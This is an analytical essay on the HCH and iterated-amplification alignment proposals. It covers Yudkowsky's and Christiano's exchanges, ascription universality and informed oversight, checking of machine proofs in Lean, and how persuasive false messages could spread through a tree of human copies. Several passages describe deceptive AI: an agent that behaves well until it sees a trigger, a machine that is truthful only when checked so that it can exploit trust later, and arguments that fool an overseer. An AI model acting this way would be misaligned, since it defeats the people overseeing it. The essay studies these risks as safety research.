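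Cousin_it thought a day was too short to learn calculus and asked Christiano to describe a typical day on each level, but Christiano didn't reply in that thread. If fluency takes 200 hours of study and a copy has 16 waking hours, the copy is more than 180 hours short. More copies don't help, because thirteen people who have each studied calculus for a day still lack the fluency of one person who has studied it for thirteen days.

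Christiano answered a version of this objection elsewhere, arguing that people can always divide up knowledge they can formalize. Fluency lets a mathematician quickly reach conclusions that would take much longer by explicit rules, but a tree has the time to follow the rules. For instance, the rule for the slope of a power of x is to multiply by the exponent, then lower the exponent by one, which turns x³ into 3x². A copy could apply this rule without knowing what a slope is.

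That covers using calculus, but the copies in Yudkowsky's puzzle have to invent something. Algebra would take them part of the way. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and a copy finds that the error is 9 when w is 0, 4 when w is 1, and 1 when w is 2. If the copy assumes that the error follows a parabola, algebra gives (w − 3)², and the copy can jump straight to w = 3, using curvature without any calculus. It could report the trick to a copy working on two weights, who would need six measurements to fit the corresponding bowl. For a million weights, the same approach takes about 500 billion measurements at every step. To invent a practical method, some copy would have to realize that a good step doesn't require knowing the whole bowl. It is hard to say whether someone who first met algebra that morning could realize this, even with excellent notes.

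Christiano recognised that working by formal rules also carries a risk. Copies that can only manipulate a theory formally may be unable to tell whether it merely makes predictions or is itself an optimizer with its own aim. He hoped that the tree could inspect the theory, because a theory that was going to subvert the tree would have to contain reasoning about how to do so, and the copies could look for that reasoning. But they would need to understand it when they found it, so this defence works only if they can split the inspection into pieces that each fit in a day.

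### Copies as parts of a computer

If the copies follow rules and understand nothing, we get the solution Yudkowsky ruled out. Ought showed that copies with pointers can carry out any computation. Weak HCH, which has no pointers, can do much the same for any number of steps that a copy can write down.

A Turing machine has a long tape of numbered squares. At each step it reads one square, looks up a rule, writes a symbol and moves one square left or right. If each square also records whether the machine is there, and in what state, then the contents of a square after any step depend only on that square and its two neighbors after the step before. A copy asked "What is in square 40 after step 1,000?" therefore asks what squares 39, 40 and 41 contained after step 999, looks up the rule on a card and answers. The questions stop at step 0, where the copies can read the starting tape. The tree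 needs around 10^477 copies, most of them repeating others' work, but idealized HCH has no limit on copies.

The program on the tape could be anything, including an AGI with aims of its own. In that case, the tree would give whatever answers served those aims, even though every copy had honestly reported what was in its square. Yudkowsky argues that letting the copies break the rules for moral reasons wouldn't help, because a copy that sees only three symbols cannot know whether changing one would prevent a disaster or cause it. He compares the copies to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine.

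So HCH's ability to compute anything in principle is no reason to trust it, because the proof of that ability has the person follow a program without using their own judgment.

But somebody has to choose the program, and Christiano's emphasis on optimization pressures helps here. Suppose the copy at the top understands a program for sorting lists and has a billion copies run it without knowing what it does. Nothing has gone wrong, because the top copy has good intentions and understood the program when it decided to use it. Now suppose the copies don't know how to solve a problem, so they try vast numbers of programs and keep whichever scores best on a test. The lower copies do the same mechanical work as before, but now no copy understands the winning program, and the search selected it for a high score, which may not match what anyone wanted the program to do.

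### What remains if the copies refuse

The *FAQ* lists among the main open problems in Christiano's agenda whether people can safely split every task we care about without, in effect, building an AGI out of human transistors. The simplest safeguard would be a rule that no copy may take part in a procedure unless some copy understands what the procedure does and why it is safe. It is unclear how much the tree could still do under this rule.

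It could still search for a house, since each comparison makes sense to the copy who makes it. It could also check very long proofs. Suppose a proof has 10,000 lines and each copy checks whether one line follows from the lines before it. If every line passes, the conclusion follows from the premises, even though no copy has understood the whole proof. This works because each permitted step preserves truth, whatever the rest of the proof is about. The copies might use such a proof to establish that Hessian-free optimization finds a low error in fewer steps under certain conditions. The rule would have to allow this kind of checking, which seems reasonable as long as some copy understands why it works.

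Nobody has a similar list of steps that preserve alignment, though one would supply the narrower assumption that Yudkowsky asked for. Christiano's candidate is that each step should add capability without adding problematic optimization, but a copy can't yet check a step for that the way it can check a line of a proof. It would have to rely on judgment, which it lacks when the subject takes longer than a day to learn. The rule would therefore exclude much of science and engineering, where people often choose an approach based on years of experience that they couldn't turn into a proof.

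Strong HCH removes some of the practical obstacles. The *FAQ* considers how the HCH of a person who doesn't know calculus could work out how to build a rocket. Zhu thinks this would be difficult for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH, where the copies can keep what they learn in a shared memory. The people would be workers in a higher-level thinking system, "much like ants in an ant colony". He says he is somewhat confused about the details. This is a plausible answer about competence, but it concedes Yudkowsky's point about alignment, since an ant doesn't understand what the colony is doing.

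A shared memory also doesn't give a copy more than a day to work. If the memory holds a million pages and a copy can read 300 of them, the copy will see 0.03% of it. Strong HCH lets a copy go back to an earlier copy that still remembers their conversation, but Yudkowsky gives each copy one cumulative day, so the earlier copy gets no extra time. If it did, strong HCH could keep the same person working for years.

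Longer days would make more difference. One commenter on Yudkowsky's critique argued that a problem such as how to upload a human mind needs at least a year of a competent scientist's reasoning, and that a tree could do this reasoning only on a "virtual machine" made of people. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working a week each, one after another, really couldn't match one scientist working for a year. The commenter agreed that they probably could, and thought it plausible that large teams of one-week scientists could safely match any human intellectual progress. Ten million scientists with ten minutes each would together have almost ten thousand times as long as one scientist with a week, but the commenter didn't believe they could match that scientist unless they acted as transistors.

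The difference is the time it takes to catch up. If reading what the others have found takes two days, a copy with a week has five days left to add something, but a copy with one day never finishes reading, however many copies there are. Another commenter feared that on the most interesting problems, catching up would take even a one-week copy the whole week. Much depends on how well the tree can condense what it learns. Calculus took great mathematicians years to work out, and students now learn it in months, but a one-day copy would need a textbook it could finish in half a day. Yudkowsky points out that such textbooks are even harder to write if the copies can't send illustrations, only text.

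This is also why Yudkowsky thinks better of a civilization of long-lived Christianos, though he adds that it could still go wrong in the ways civilizations do. People who live long enough can understand the ideas they are using, so they can apply their values to them. He doesn't count this in favour of Christiano's scheme because the training needs many examples of people at work, and there would be too few if each person had to work for a month.

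That reason doesn't apply to idealized HCH, where a copy can have as much time as we like. In ten years, a clever person could easily learn calculus and everything else that Hessian-free optimization requires, so the puzzle as Yudkowsky posed it largely doesn't arise if each copy has ten years. It would arise again only if HCH needed an idea that takes longer than that to grasp. But training could hardly approximate an HCH with ten-year copies, since nobody could collect thousands of examples of a person thinking about one question for a decade.

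## Ramanujan: whether HCH can know what a more gifted reasoner knows

A clever person could learn calculus in ten years because other people have worked out how to explain it. Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who died in 1920, couldn't explain how he reached his results. He wrote down nearly 3,900 of them, credited them to his family goddess, and described visions of scrolls covered in mathematics. Mathematicians have since proved nearly all of his claims.

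Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) imagines a theorem-proving AI that reasons as Ramanujan did, and asks whether a tree of ordinary people could know whatever it knows. Zhu thinks people who spell out their reasoning in words can check such results, since mathematicians have checked most of Ramanujan's. But he has no intuition for why they should be able to reproduce the insight behind the results, and he knows of no mathematician since Ramanujan who has had that insight.

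Yudkowsky's puzzle was about understanding that exists only in the tree as a whole. Here the understanding is in a machine outside the tree, and the copies have to judge its answers.

### What it means to know everything he knows

The terms in Zhu's question come from Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), which tries to define what it is for one reasoner to be better informed than another. Christiano represents beliefs as estimates. For a quantity X, such as next year's rainfall, or a number that is 1 if a theorem is true and 0 if it is false, E[X] is our best estimate. Eᴬ[X] is the estimate of a question-answering system A, such as HCH, and Eᶜ[X] is that of a computation C, such as Zhu's theorem prover. From our point of view, A epistemically dominates C if

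E[X | Φ(Eᴬ, Eᶜ)] = E[Eᴬ[X] | Φ(Eᴬ, Eᶜ)]

for every bounded quantity X and every Φ, where Φ is a piece of information about the two sets of estimates. Christiano adds that Φ should be simple to define and, roughly, that finitely many estimates, each known to finite precision, should be enough to confirm it.

In words, whatever we learn about what A and C believe, our best estimate is the estimate we expect A to have. If we learn that the tree gives a conjecture a 90% chance of being true and the theorem prover gives it 20%, we settle on 90%, because we expect the tree to have already accounted for anything the theorem prover knows.

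No reasoner could be more accurate than C on every question, so Christiano could not use that simpler requirement for A. A doctor who learns that a patient smokes will raise the estimated risk of lung cancer, and so becomes less accurate about the smokers who never get it. Christiano would have liked to compare what A and C know, but he had no definition of knowledge or justified belief. His standard therefore depends on who is judging, and it requires A to know everything the judge knows. For instance, a debate between AI systems with Alice as referee can meet the standard from Christiano's point of view only if he believes that Alice knows everything he does.

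We can find out what HCH believes by asking it. This won't work for C, which may not use our language or may hide what it has worked out, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C. Suppose a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number were composite. We can reasonably say that the program knows 113,327 is prime. Rohin Shah's example of an unreasonable ascription is saying that a program that always answers "yes" knows Fermat's Last Theorem is true. The program would answer "yes" even if the theorem were false, so anyone who credits it with this knowledge has supplied the knowledge themselves. Christiano has no exact definition of "reasonable", but the main idea is that the ascription shouldn't do the difficult reasoning for C.

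No fixed system could dominate every computation, because there is always a computation more sophisticated than the system. Christiano therefore lets the system grow with the computation. A[C] is the version of A with enough resources to deal with C. A is ascription universal if, for every computation C and every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C, A[C] epistemically dominates C. In the idealized case, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. In the practical case, it can also use C as a hint, for example by reading a record of C running.

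### The argument that a universal overseer gives good rewards

Christiano believes that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH is ascription universal. If a new model can know something relevant that its overseers (the person and copies of the previous model) cannot find out, those overseers may reward the model for the wrong things. He also hopes HCH could use ascription universality to check its own reasoning.

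Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an earlier statement of the problem, warns that an overseer may be unable to give an agent the right rewards even if the overseer is smarter than the agent. In Christiano's example, an agent is supposed to write an original novel but copies from an existing book. The agent knows which book it used, but a brilliant reader who has never seen that book may praise the result.

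A universal overseer would know about the copying because the agent does. Christiano has a short argument that the overseer's rewards would then lead the agent to actions we would endorse. Let U(a) be how good action a really is for us, on a scale with a highest and a lowest value.

1. The overseer gives each action the reward Eᴬ[U(a)], its own estimate of how good the action is. **Assumption:** U is well defined, and the overseer reports its estimate honestly.
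2. The agent chooses between a₁ and a₂ and takes the one with the higher reward. **Assumption:** training has worked, and the agent behaves the same way in new situations.
3. The agent takes a₁. Ignoring ties, this tells us that Eᴬ[U(a₁) − U(a₂)] is greater than zero. This step is only arithmetic.
4. We have learned something about the overseer's estimates, so we can use it as Φ, with U(a₁) − U(a₂) as X. Our own estimate of the difference is then what we expect the overseer's to be, which is greater than zero, so we also expect a₁ to be the better action. **Assumption:** the overseer epistemically dominates the agent from our point of view.

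Φ can also include everything the agent believes. Even if we learned everything the agent knew when it chose, we would still agree with the overseer's reward.

The assumption about new situations is a large one. An agent might behave well until it sees the prime factors of a particular enormous number. Nobody can factor the number during training, so the agent never misbehaves and always earns high rewards. An overseer who knows everything the agent knows might not notice anything wrong, because the agent doesn't really know that it will turn against its owners. Christiano would use other methods here, such as examining the agent's internals to find situations in which it would behave badly. Idealized HCH contains no trained agent, but the tree would face the same problem with any program it tests and then relies on.

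Shah pointed out a different weakness in the assumption of dominance. The equation describes our trust in the overseer, not whether the overseer is right, so an overseer could satisfy it with arguments that are convincing but invalid. If the overseer always found the most convincing argument that exists, we might defer to it no matter what we learned about its beliefs and the agent's, and be wrong every time.

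Christiano concedes that it would be better to know that an agent will fail to trick the overseer than merely to expect it. He thinks the weaker result should be good enough. His reason is that we worry about AI safety because we expect that something bad might happen, and the technique would remove our reasons for expecting it. This argument is persuasive if the technique removes those reasons by informing us, but a convincing fallacy would remove them just as effectively.

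Shah believes, though he isn't sure, that part of the hope is to keep such fallacies out by showing each person only a small set of safe inputs. Christiano wants such a restriction because he expects people to behave badly if they have to respond to arbitrary complex inputs. But people can use some of their knowledge only when they see a lot of material at once, so a person who sees only short messages no longer knows everything we know. Under Christiano's own definition, the tree is then not universal from our point of view. He suggests judging it from a similarly limited point of view, and admits that this risks begging the question of whether that point of view is good enough. In the comments, he compares this to learning that you would expect an AI to do well if you didn't know much chemistry. He thinks you should be pretty happy to hear this, even though the AI might still cause a disaster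 that your knowledge of chemistry would have let you predict.

### The house-number puzzle

Zhu quotes a story about how Ramanujan worked. A street has houses numbered from 1 to n, and the numbers below house x add up to the same total as the numbers above it. The task is to find n and x for a street of 50 to 500 houses. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on, which solved the puzzle for streets of every length. When his friend Mahalanobis asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, had asked himself which one, and "then the answer came to my mind."

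A tree could solve the original puzzle without any insight. The condition works out to x² = n(n + 1)/2, so 451 copies could each take one value of n and test whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square. Only n = 288 passes, with x = 204. But Ramanujan's answer gives far more than this. One continued fraction that works is

√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + ...)))

If we cut it off after more and more terms, the first fractions we get are 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Every other fraction, starting with 3/2, describes a street, where n is half of the top number minus 1, or (top − 1)/2, and x is half the bottom number. So 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204, while 99/70 gives a street with 49 houses, one too few for the puzzle.

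Suppose a tree could consult a machine that produces answers like this one. It would be easiest to trust the machine's track record, and Christiano allows this up to a point. He says a universal reasoner may use an intuition simply because it works. If the machine's answers have always been true, the tree can infer that the machine generally gives true answers and accept the next one, even if nobody can check it.

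A track record is good evidence against ordinary mistakes. If a machine is right 99% of the time, the chance that 3,900 answers in a row are all correct is about 1 in 10^17. But the record is no evidence against a machine that tells the truth whenever someone can check and lies when it would gain by lying, because that machine would have produced the same 3,900 answers. If the tree starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the machine is honest rather than this kind of liar, the odds should still be 99 to 1 afterwards.

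One critic worried that the tree might assign almost 50% probability to the machine being right only where someone can check. Christiano asked where the 50% came from, and added that such a machine is probably not catastrophic unless it is also trying to push the system off course. Even a much lower probability could be a problem if the tree relies on many machines. If each of a hundred machines has an independent 1% chance of being right only where someone can check, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is.

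Christiano agrees that the track record fails when the machine has its own aim and gives true answers to earn trust that it will later exploit. The answers don't reveal this plan, but the machine knows it, so a tree that epistemically dominates the machine must know it too.

### Reconstructing the reasoning

The tree could try to find out how the machine reaches its answers. Zhu understood, "perhaps erroneously", that HCH would have to replicate Ramanujan's intuitions to be ascription universal. Christiano asks for somewhat less, because the tree has to understand what facts the machine knows but not everything it does. His example is linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. Running it is much easier than designing a good line by hand, but he thinks it probably doesn't know anything that we don't.

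Other programs may contain much more knowledge, and Christiano describes one whose reasoning would seem alien to us. It predicts whether the stock market will go up by filling in a large table. Each row and each column stands for a possible fact, and the entry where they meet is the probability that both facts are true. The entries have to be consistent. For example, if rain and wind together always lead to a cancelled match, the entry for "rain and wind" cannot be higher than the entry for "rain and cancelled match". The program picks the consistent table that scores highest on a fixed formula, then reads its prediction from a single entry. If the predictions are usually good, the other entries probably contain true information about the world too, but the program contains no record of which fact each row stands for.

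HCH would have to search for the right labels. Christiano hopes they would stand out because they explain both why the table obeys its rules and why its predictions come true. With the wrong labels, at least one of these would look like a coincidence. He calls this discussion "pretty speculative". For Zhu's theorem prover, HCH would need to find and label whatever makes a continued fraction come to mind.

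Examining the trained system may not be enough either. In *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019), Hubinger imagines replacing a deceptive AI system with a list of the answers it would have given to every possible input. The list gives the same deceptive answers but does no reasoning, so someone who examined only the list might find no hidden beliefs and conclude that it was safe. Ramanujan's notebooks are a harmless example, since Ramanujan did all the reasoning behind them. Hubinger thinks training could have a similar effect on a real system by building in unsafe responses without the reasoning that led to them. The overseer would therefore need to understand the whole training process as well as the system it produced. Christiano agrees that this is the right target, because the process that produced the list may not be easy to "dominate", in his terms, even though the list is.

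### How much reconstruction would cost

A commenter on Zhu's question found it plausible that HCH could reverse engineer the theorem prover, but didn't see why it should do so quickly. Christiano assumes that HCH with a budget of kN can dominate any computation that HCH could simulate with a budget of N, where k is a small constant. The commenter thought the budget needed could grow much faster than N, perhaps faster than any fixed power of N, because understanding an algorithm can require new theory. To understand an artificial Ramanujan, for instance, HCH might need a good theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved.

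Ramanujan's notebooks offer some support for this view. As late as 2011 and 2012, researchers were finding that brief comments in his writings contained deep results that nobody had suspected for almost a century. A reasoner's conclusions can therefore be available for a long time before anyone else understands them. This isn't a fair test of HCH, because those researchers could not see Ramanujan's reasoning, whereas HCH could have a full record of the machine's computation.

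The number of steps needed to understand a computation matters even for idealized HCH, which has no limit on copies, because a tree of any given size can also run computations of about its own size, with the copies acting as parts of a computer. Suppose the tree is limited to 10^12 steps. If understanding a computation of N steps takes 10N steps, the tree can understand computations of up to 10^11 steps. If it takes N² steps, the limit is a million steps, and if it takes 2^N, the limit is about 40. A tree with no limit on steps could understand computations of any length in all three cases, but a real system that approximates HCH could not.

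Another commenter replied that HCH could reject any computation it cannot understand within kN steps, but didn't think Christiano was arguing for this version. Like the other cautious rules, this one would have a drawback, since it would probably have excluded Ramanujan. Christiano has described the same dilemma with an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with a physics argument that people can't understand. If people reject every such proposal, they give up a large range of things that AI could do.

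Hints might reduce the amount of computation HCH needs. In the comments on his own post, Christiano says he is aiming for results such as showing that HCH with advice and a budget of kn dominates HCH with no advice and a budget of n. The advice would be the most informative text of a limited length. For example, the short hint "Try the continued fraction of √2" would save a tree most of the work on the house-number puzzle. However, finding the best advice would take the kind of search through all possible texts that worried Saunders.

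### Checking a proof instead

Zhu seems right that people could at least check Ramanujan's results. The continued fraction amounts to a rule for getting from one street to the next. If n and x are a solution, so are 3n + 4x + 1 and 2n + 3x + 1. For example, 49 and 35 lead to 288 and 204. A copy who knows only algebra can confirm that the rule always gives another solution, without knowing how Ramanujan thought of it.

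The same approach works for much longer arguments. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released it only as code because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

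The checking divides up easily, as it did for the imaginary proof of 10,000 lines. A Lean proof consists of declarations, mostly definitions and theorems, and a checker can take each one separately if it can refer to the earlier ones. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a check of all 175,187 files. An independently written checker also accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the results depend. If HCH used one copy for each declaration, it would need little more than a thousandth as many copies as the ten-level tree that cousin_it and Christiano discussed. Many declarations would be too long for one person, but the copies could split them further by following Lean's rules, without any new ideas.

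Unlike a track record, this method works even if the prover is dishonest. Mathematician Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) sets out the tests that AI-written Lean code should pass before anyone relies on it, including a check that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities used several checkers, including two that have been proved, taking set theory for granted, to accept no false proof. They ran these checks on an inert export that malicious code in the original files could not affect. Nobody needs to trust Claude to accept the result. People did have to judge whether the formal statement of the hypothesis was correct, but it is short and experts had already vetted it.

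HCH could therefore come to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it would not know everything that Claude knows. It would also have to find out, for instance, which ideas make the proof work and where else they might apply, if it is reasonable to ascribe such beliefs to Claude. Mathematicians are still working out which ideas make the proof work. Rubinstein has used AI models to write a 265-page draft guide, but it reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the Lean proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to reconstruct a machine's reasoning without much effort, although people again had a powerful AI to help them.

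Until someone has done that work, the copy at the top of the tree would be in the position Benjamin Friedman describes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but considers this basically an appeal to authority.

Successfully checking a proof also doesn't verify the explanation that comes with it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying one of OpenAI's results on the equations of fluid flow does not match the written proof. A machine could give the tree a valid formal proof with a misleading account of why the proof works.

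Many of the claims that matter most to an overseer have no formal statement to check. Nobody knows how to write in Lean that a plan is good for the person who asked for it, or that a machine isn't waiting for a chance to exploit their trust. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for methods that estimate how a neural network will behave from a description such as its weights, rather than from examples of its output. This would avoid some of the problems with track records. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists a mathematically well-defined account of what behaviour to reward among the ingredients still needed. The argument about the universal overseer depends on such an account, because it uses U. Without one, the copies have to judge a plan by arguments in ordinary language.

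## A persuasive false answer: whether corruption spreads up the tree

An argument in ordinary language can be convincing but wrong, and the copies in an HCH tree pass arguments to one another many times. Wentworth thinks this could corrupt HCH's answers through memetic selection, in which the messages that spread need not be true, even if every copy is honest and does its best.

### An urgent message from below

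In Wentworth's example, a copy far down the tree ignores its task and instead replies that "the top-level question asker urgently needs to know X!", along with an argument for X. If the argument is persuasive enough, the copy above includes it in its own answer, the next copy does the same, and X eventually reaches the top.

The house tree shows why a conscientious copy might pass a false answer up. Suppose a copy on level 15 should be checking the buses in one neighbourhood, but something in the records convinces it that house prices are about to collapse. It writes a warning to the buyer instead of a report on buses. The copy on level 14 receives nineteen ordinary reports and one alarming one, which it can't check within its hour. Dropping a true warning could lose the buyer their savings, while passing on a false one would waste a few minutes of someone's time. If the first mistake is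 a thousand times as bad as the second, the copy should pass the warning on whenever it thinks the chance that the warning is true is more than about one in a thousand.

The copies further up can reason in the same way. By the time the warning reaches the top copy, thirteen copies have passed it on, so it looks well supported although nobody has checked it. The top copy can still send down a new question about house prices, but the copies who look into it may find the same argument convincing.

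Good intentions don't prevent this, because they only affect what a copy does with the messages it receives, and those messages depend on what the copies below found worth repeating. In a huge tree, many copies will go wrong in many different ways, and the copies above them will have to choose between the results. Wentworth expects the messages that reach the top to be ones that people are extremely likely to pass on. He adds that people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers without really meaning to. This makes an answer more convincing, so it gets passed further up the tree than one from a copy who listed all its doubts.

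Christiano has the same worry. In *Universality and consequentialism within HCH* (2019), he expects selection among the messages of 10^100 people to be much stronger than the natural selection that produced humans. Only about 10^11 people have ever lived. Natural selection produced creatures with their own aims without anyone intending it, and selection among messages might do something similar inside HCH.

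### How far a corrupt answer spreads

A simple model shows when this would matter. It is only an illustration, and none of the disputants proposed it. Call an answer corrupt if it spreads some message instead of answering the question. Let x be the share of corrupt answers on one level of the tree. Each copy on the level above asks b questions, and each corrupt answer it reads has a probability p of making its own answer corrupt. The copy also has a small probability e of going wrong without any help. The share of corrupt answers on its level is then

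1 − (1 − e)(1 − px)^b

Here (1 − px)^b is the chance that none of the b answers corrupts the copy, and 1 − e is the chance that it doesn't go wrong by itself. Copies on the bottom level ask nobody, so their share is just e. If each copy asks ten questions and e is one in a million, the chance of a corrupt answer at the top is as follows:

| p | b × p | 10 levels | 20 levels | Very deep tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
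| 5% | 0.5 | 2 in a million | 2 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 8% | 0.8 | 4 in a million | 5 in a million | 5 in a million |
| 12% | 1.2 | 26 in a million | 187 in a million | 34% |
| 20% | 2 | 0.1% | 52% | 84% |

The share of corrupt answers grows on the way up the tree if b × p is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Only one copy reads each answer, so the number of corrupt answers can fall even while their share rises. With ten levels, the bottom has a billion copies and about 1,000 corrupt answers. If p is 20%, about 200 of these corrupt their readers. But the next level has only 100 million copies, so the share of corrupt answers doubles from about one in a million to about two in a million.

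Depth matters a great deal above this threshold. The ten-level tree that cousin_it and Christiano discussed would give a corrupt answer about one time in a thousand even at 20%, a rate many people would accept. A tree of 10^100 copies who ask ten questions each has about 100 levels, which is enough to bring the share very close to the value in the last column.

In the model, corruption also spreads less in narrow trees. If each copy asks only two questions, b × p is 0.4 when p is 20%, and the share of corrupt answers stays below two in a million at any depth. But such a tree needs 31 levels instead of ten to have a billion copies on the bottom level, so a useful discovery at the bottom has to be passed up intact 30 times instead of nine.

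The argument so far assumes that every corrupt message is equally likely to spread, which ignores selection for the more persuasive ones. Suppose one copy in a million writes a corrupt message that persuades 5% of its readers, and one in a billion writes one that persuades half of them. In a ten-level tree, the weaker kind accounts for about two corrupt answers in a million at the top, while the stronger kind accounts for about 2,400 in a million, despite starting out a thousand times rarer. A larger tree would also contain messages too rare to appear in this one, some of which might persuade nearly everyone.

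The model leaves out much that would help the copies. They can compare a strange answer with the other nine, ask a new question about it, or notice that it has nothing to do with what they asked. But the model also treats the copies' reactions as independent, when copies of one person are likely to fall for the same things. Corruption could also spread down the tree, because a persuaded copy chooses what to ask next. A copy that ignores every urgent message has a p of zero, but it will also ignore the true ones, such as a colleague's warning about a fatal mistake in the plan.

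### Attractors that look like ordinary people

Charlie Steiner, who has tried to work out whether HCH would be aligned, thinks the messages to worry about look much more ordinary than cousin_it's universal answer, which brainwashes whoever reads it.

He begins with a scene from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, in which Harry tries to factor 181,429 using a note from his future self. Harry plans to multiply the two numbers on the note, then send the same pair back in time if the product is right and a different pair if it is wrong. He expects the only consistent outcome to be a note with the correct factors, 397 and 457. Instead, the note reads "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME", and he is so frightened that he copies it out and sends it back. That outcome is also consistent. Harry had designed his procedure to settle on a stable message, but had wrongly assumed that only the correct factors would be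 stable.

Steiner looks for stable messages of this kind, or attractors, in HCH. One of his examples is very sad text. If a person who reads very sad text reliably writes a very sad reply, the mood can continue through many copies, whatever the original question was. Good habits could also spread this way, if well-reasoned answers prompt the next copy to reason well.

Real people are not so predictable, and what a copy writes also depends on its question and its other answers. Steiner therefore speaks of probable attractors, which usually reproduce themselves and may last for many levels or only a few. The ones that last must also repair themselves. A flashing pattern that brainwashes people into reproducing it exactly is a poor attractor, because a single copying error may ruin it. But a sad message can survive copying errors if even a somewhat sad version makes people very sad. People's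 normal reactions correct the errors, so Steiner expects the most durable attractors to look like ordinary human nature "turned up to 11".

Suppose the house-buyer is a bit of a worrier. A copy finds two burglaries in a street and describes the area as "possibly unsafe". The copy above takes this as a warning from someone who has looked at the evidence, and writes "unsafe". The next copy up rules out the neighbourhood. Each copy has reacted as the buyer usually would to such a report, and none has written anything it didn't believe. But if the buyer had seen the two burglary records, they might have decided not to worry.

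Nobody could identify a false argument here, and no copy had a hostile aim. Steiner thinks attractors like this would still make the answers worse, because they persist because of human psychological weaknesses rather than good reasoning. He also doubts that any single attractor for good reasoning works for every question.

One commenter objected that if people could plausibly solve a problem, a reliable imitation of them could solve it too. If the imitation ends up in a strange attractor, the commenter argued, our own research is presumably heading for one as well, so HCH makes nothing worse. Steiner agreed that an ordinary life may also have attractors. But he thought the attractors in HCH should be larger, longer-lasting and weirder because the copies all have the same psychology. The copies also exchange far less information than a person passes on to their own future self. For example,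 someone can wake up with a vague feeling that yesterday's argument was too gloomy, which a new copy wouldn't inherit because it receives only the argument.

### How easily people accept a false argument

The model depends heavily on p, which nobody has measured for HCH, but there is good evidence on how far a strong persuader can move people in a text conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people talked to an AI model or a human. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, typically discussed it for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI models moved them about 14 points further than a chat about something unrelated did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed about 8, despite choosing the topics and having about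 eight paid hours to prepare. In the fourth experiment, people could give away any part of a £1 bonus. An AI model raised the average donation to a children's charity by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

The findings about truth matter more for HCH. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much it persuaded people, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. Whether people felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

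Of the people who opposed a policy at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model. This figure isn't directly comparable to 10%, the threshold for a tree in which each copy asks ten questions, because someone who changes their mind about a policy hasn't abandoned a task and may never mention the policy to anyone else.

The setting also differs from HCH in ways that probably made people easier to persuade. They were online volunteers, paid about £12 an hour, and little depended on whether they were right. Nobody had warned them about clever arguments. A copy in HCH would have far more time, could ask other copies to check each claim, and might have spent a month training to handle such arguments. The models were also instructed to persuade, whereas idealized HCH contains no such persuader unless selection produces one or the copies run one.

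Other differences make HCH look worse. The people in the experiments were talking to strangers, and a copy may well trust its own copies more. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effect faded from about 13 points to 2 when they asked the same people again five to ten months later. That is reassuring about elections, but a copy has to write its answer the same day, before the effect has had time to fade. We can't estimate p from this study, but the results make it hard to assume that a sensible person will recognise a false argument as false.

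### Christiano's filter

Christiano's main defence is to have HCH check its own work. His 2019 post describes a filtered version of HCH, which works roughly like this:

1. A copy answers a question as usual, except that it puts its subquestions to filtered HCH. The system keeps a transcript of all the questions and answers.
2. Filtered HCH looks for the best argument that something in the transcript is corrupt.
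3. Filtered HCH judges whether the transcript is corrupt in light of that argument.
4. The system carries out steps 2 and 3 three times and goes with the majority.
5. If the majority finds the transcript corrupt, the system returns a special symbol instead of the answer.

The copies who produced the transcript trusted the answers they received, but the checkers treat the same answers as suspect. In the house tree, a checker might ask why a report on buses contains a forecast of house prices.

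We can roughly estimate how often the filter would fail. Suppose each run of HCH has a probability ε of becoming corrupt, regardless of the question and independently of other runs. A check takes k times as much work, so its probability of becoming corrupt is about kε. The filter lets a corrupt transcript through only if at least two of the three checks go wrong, which has a probability of about 3k²ε². If ε is one in a million and k is 10, each check goes wrong one time in 100,000, and at least two go wrong about three times in 10 billion. This overestimates the filter's failure rate, because it includes runs in which the original answer was fine.

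Checking has a drawback even with unlimited copies, because a longer check has more opportunities to go wrong. If k is 1,000, the chance that two of the three checks fail is about three in a million, which is higher than the chance that the original run became corrupt.

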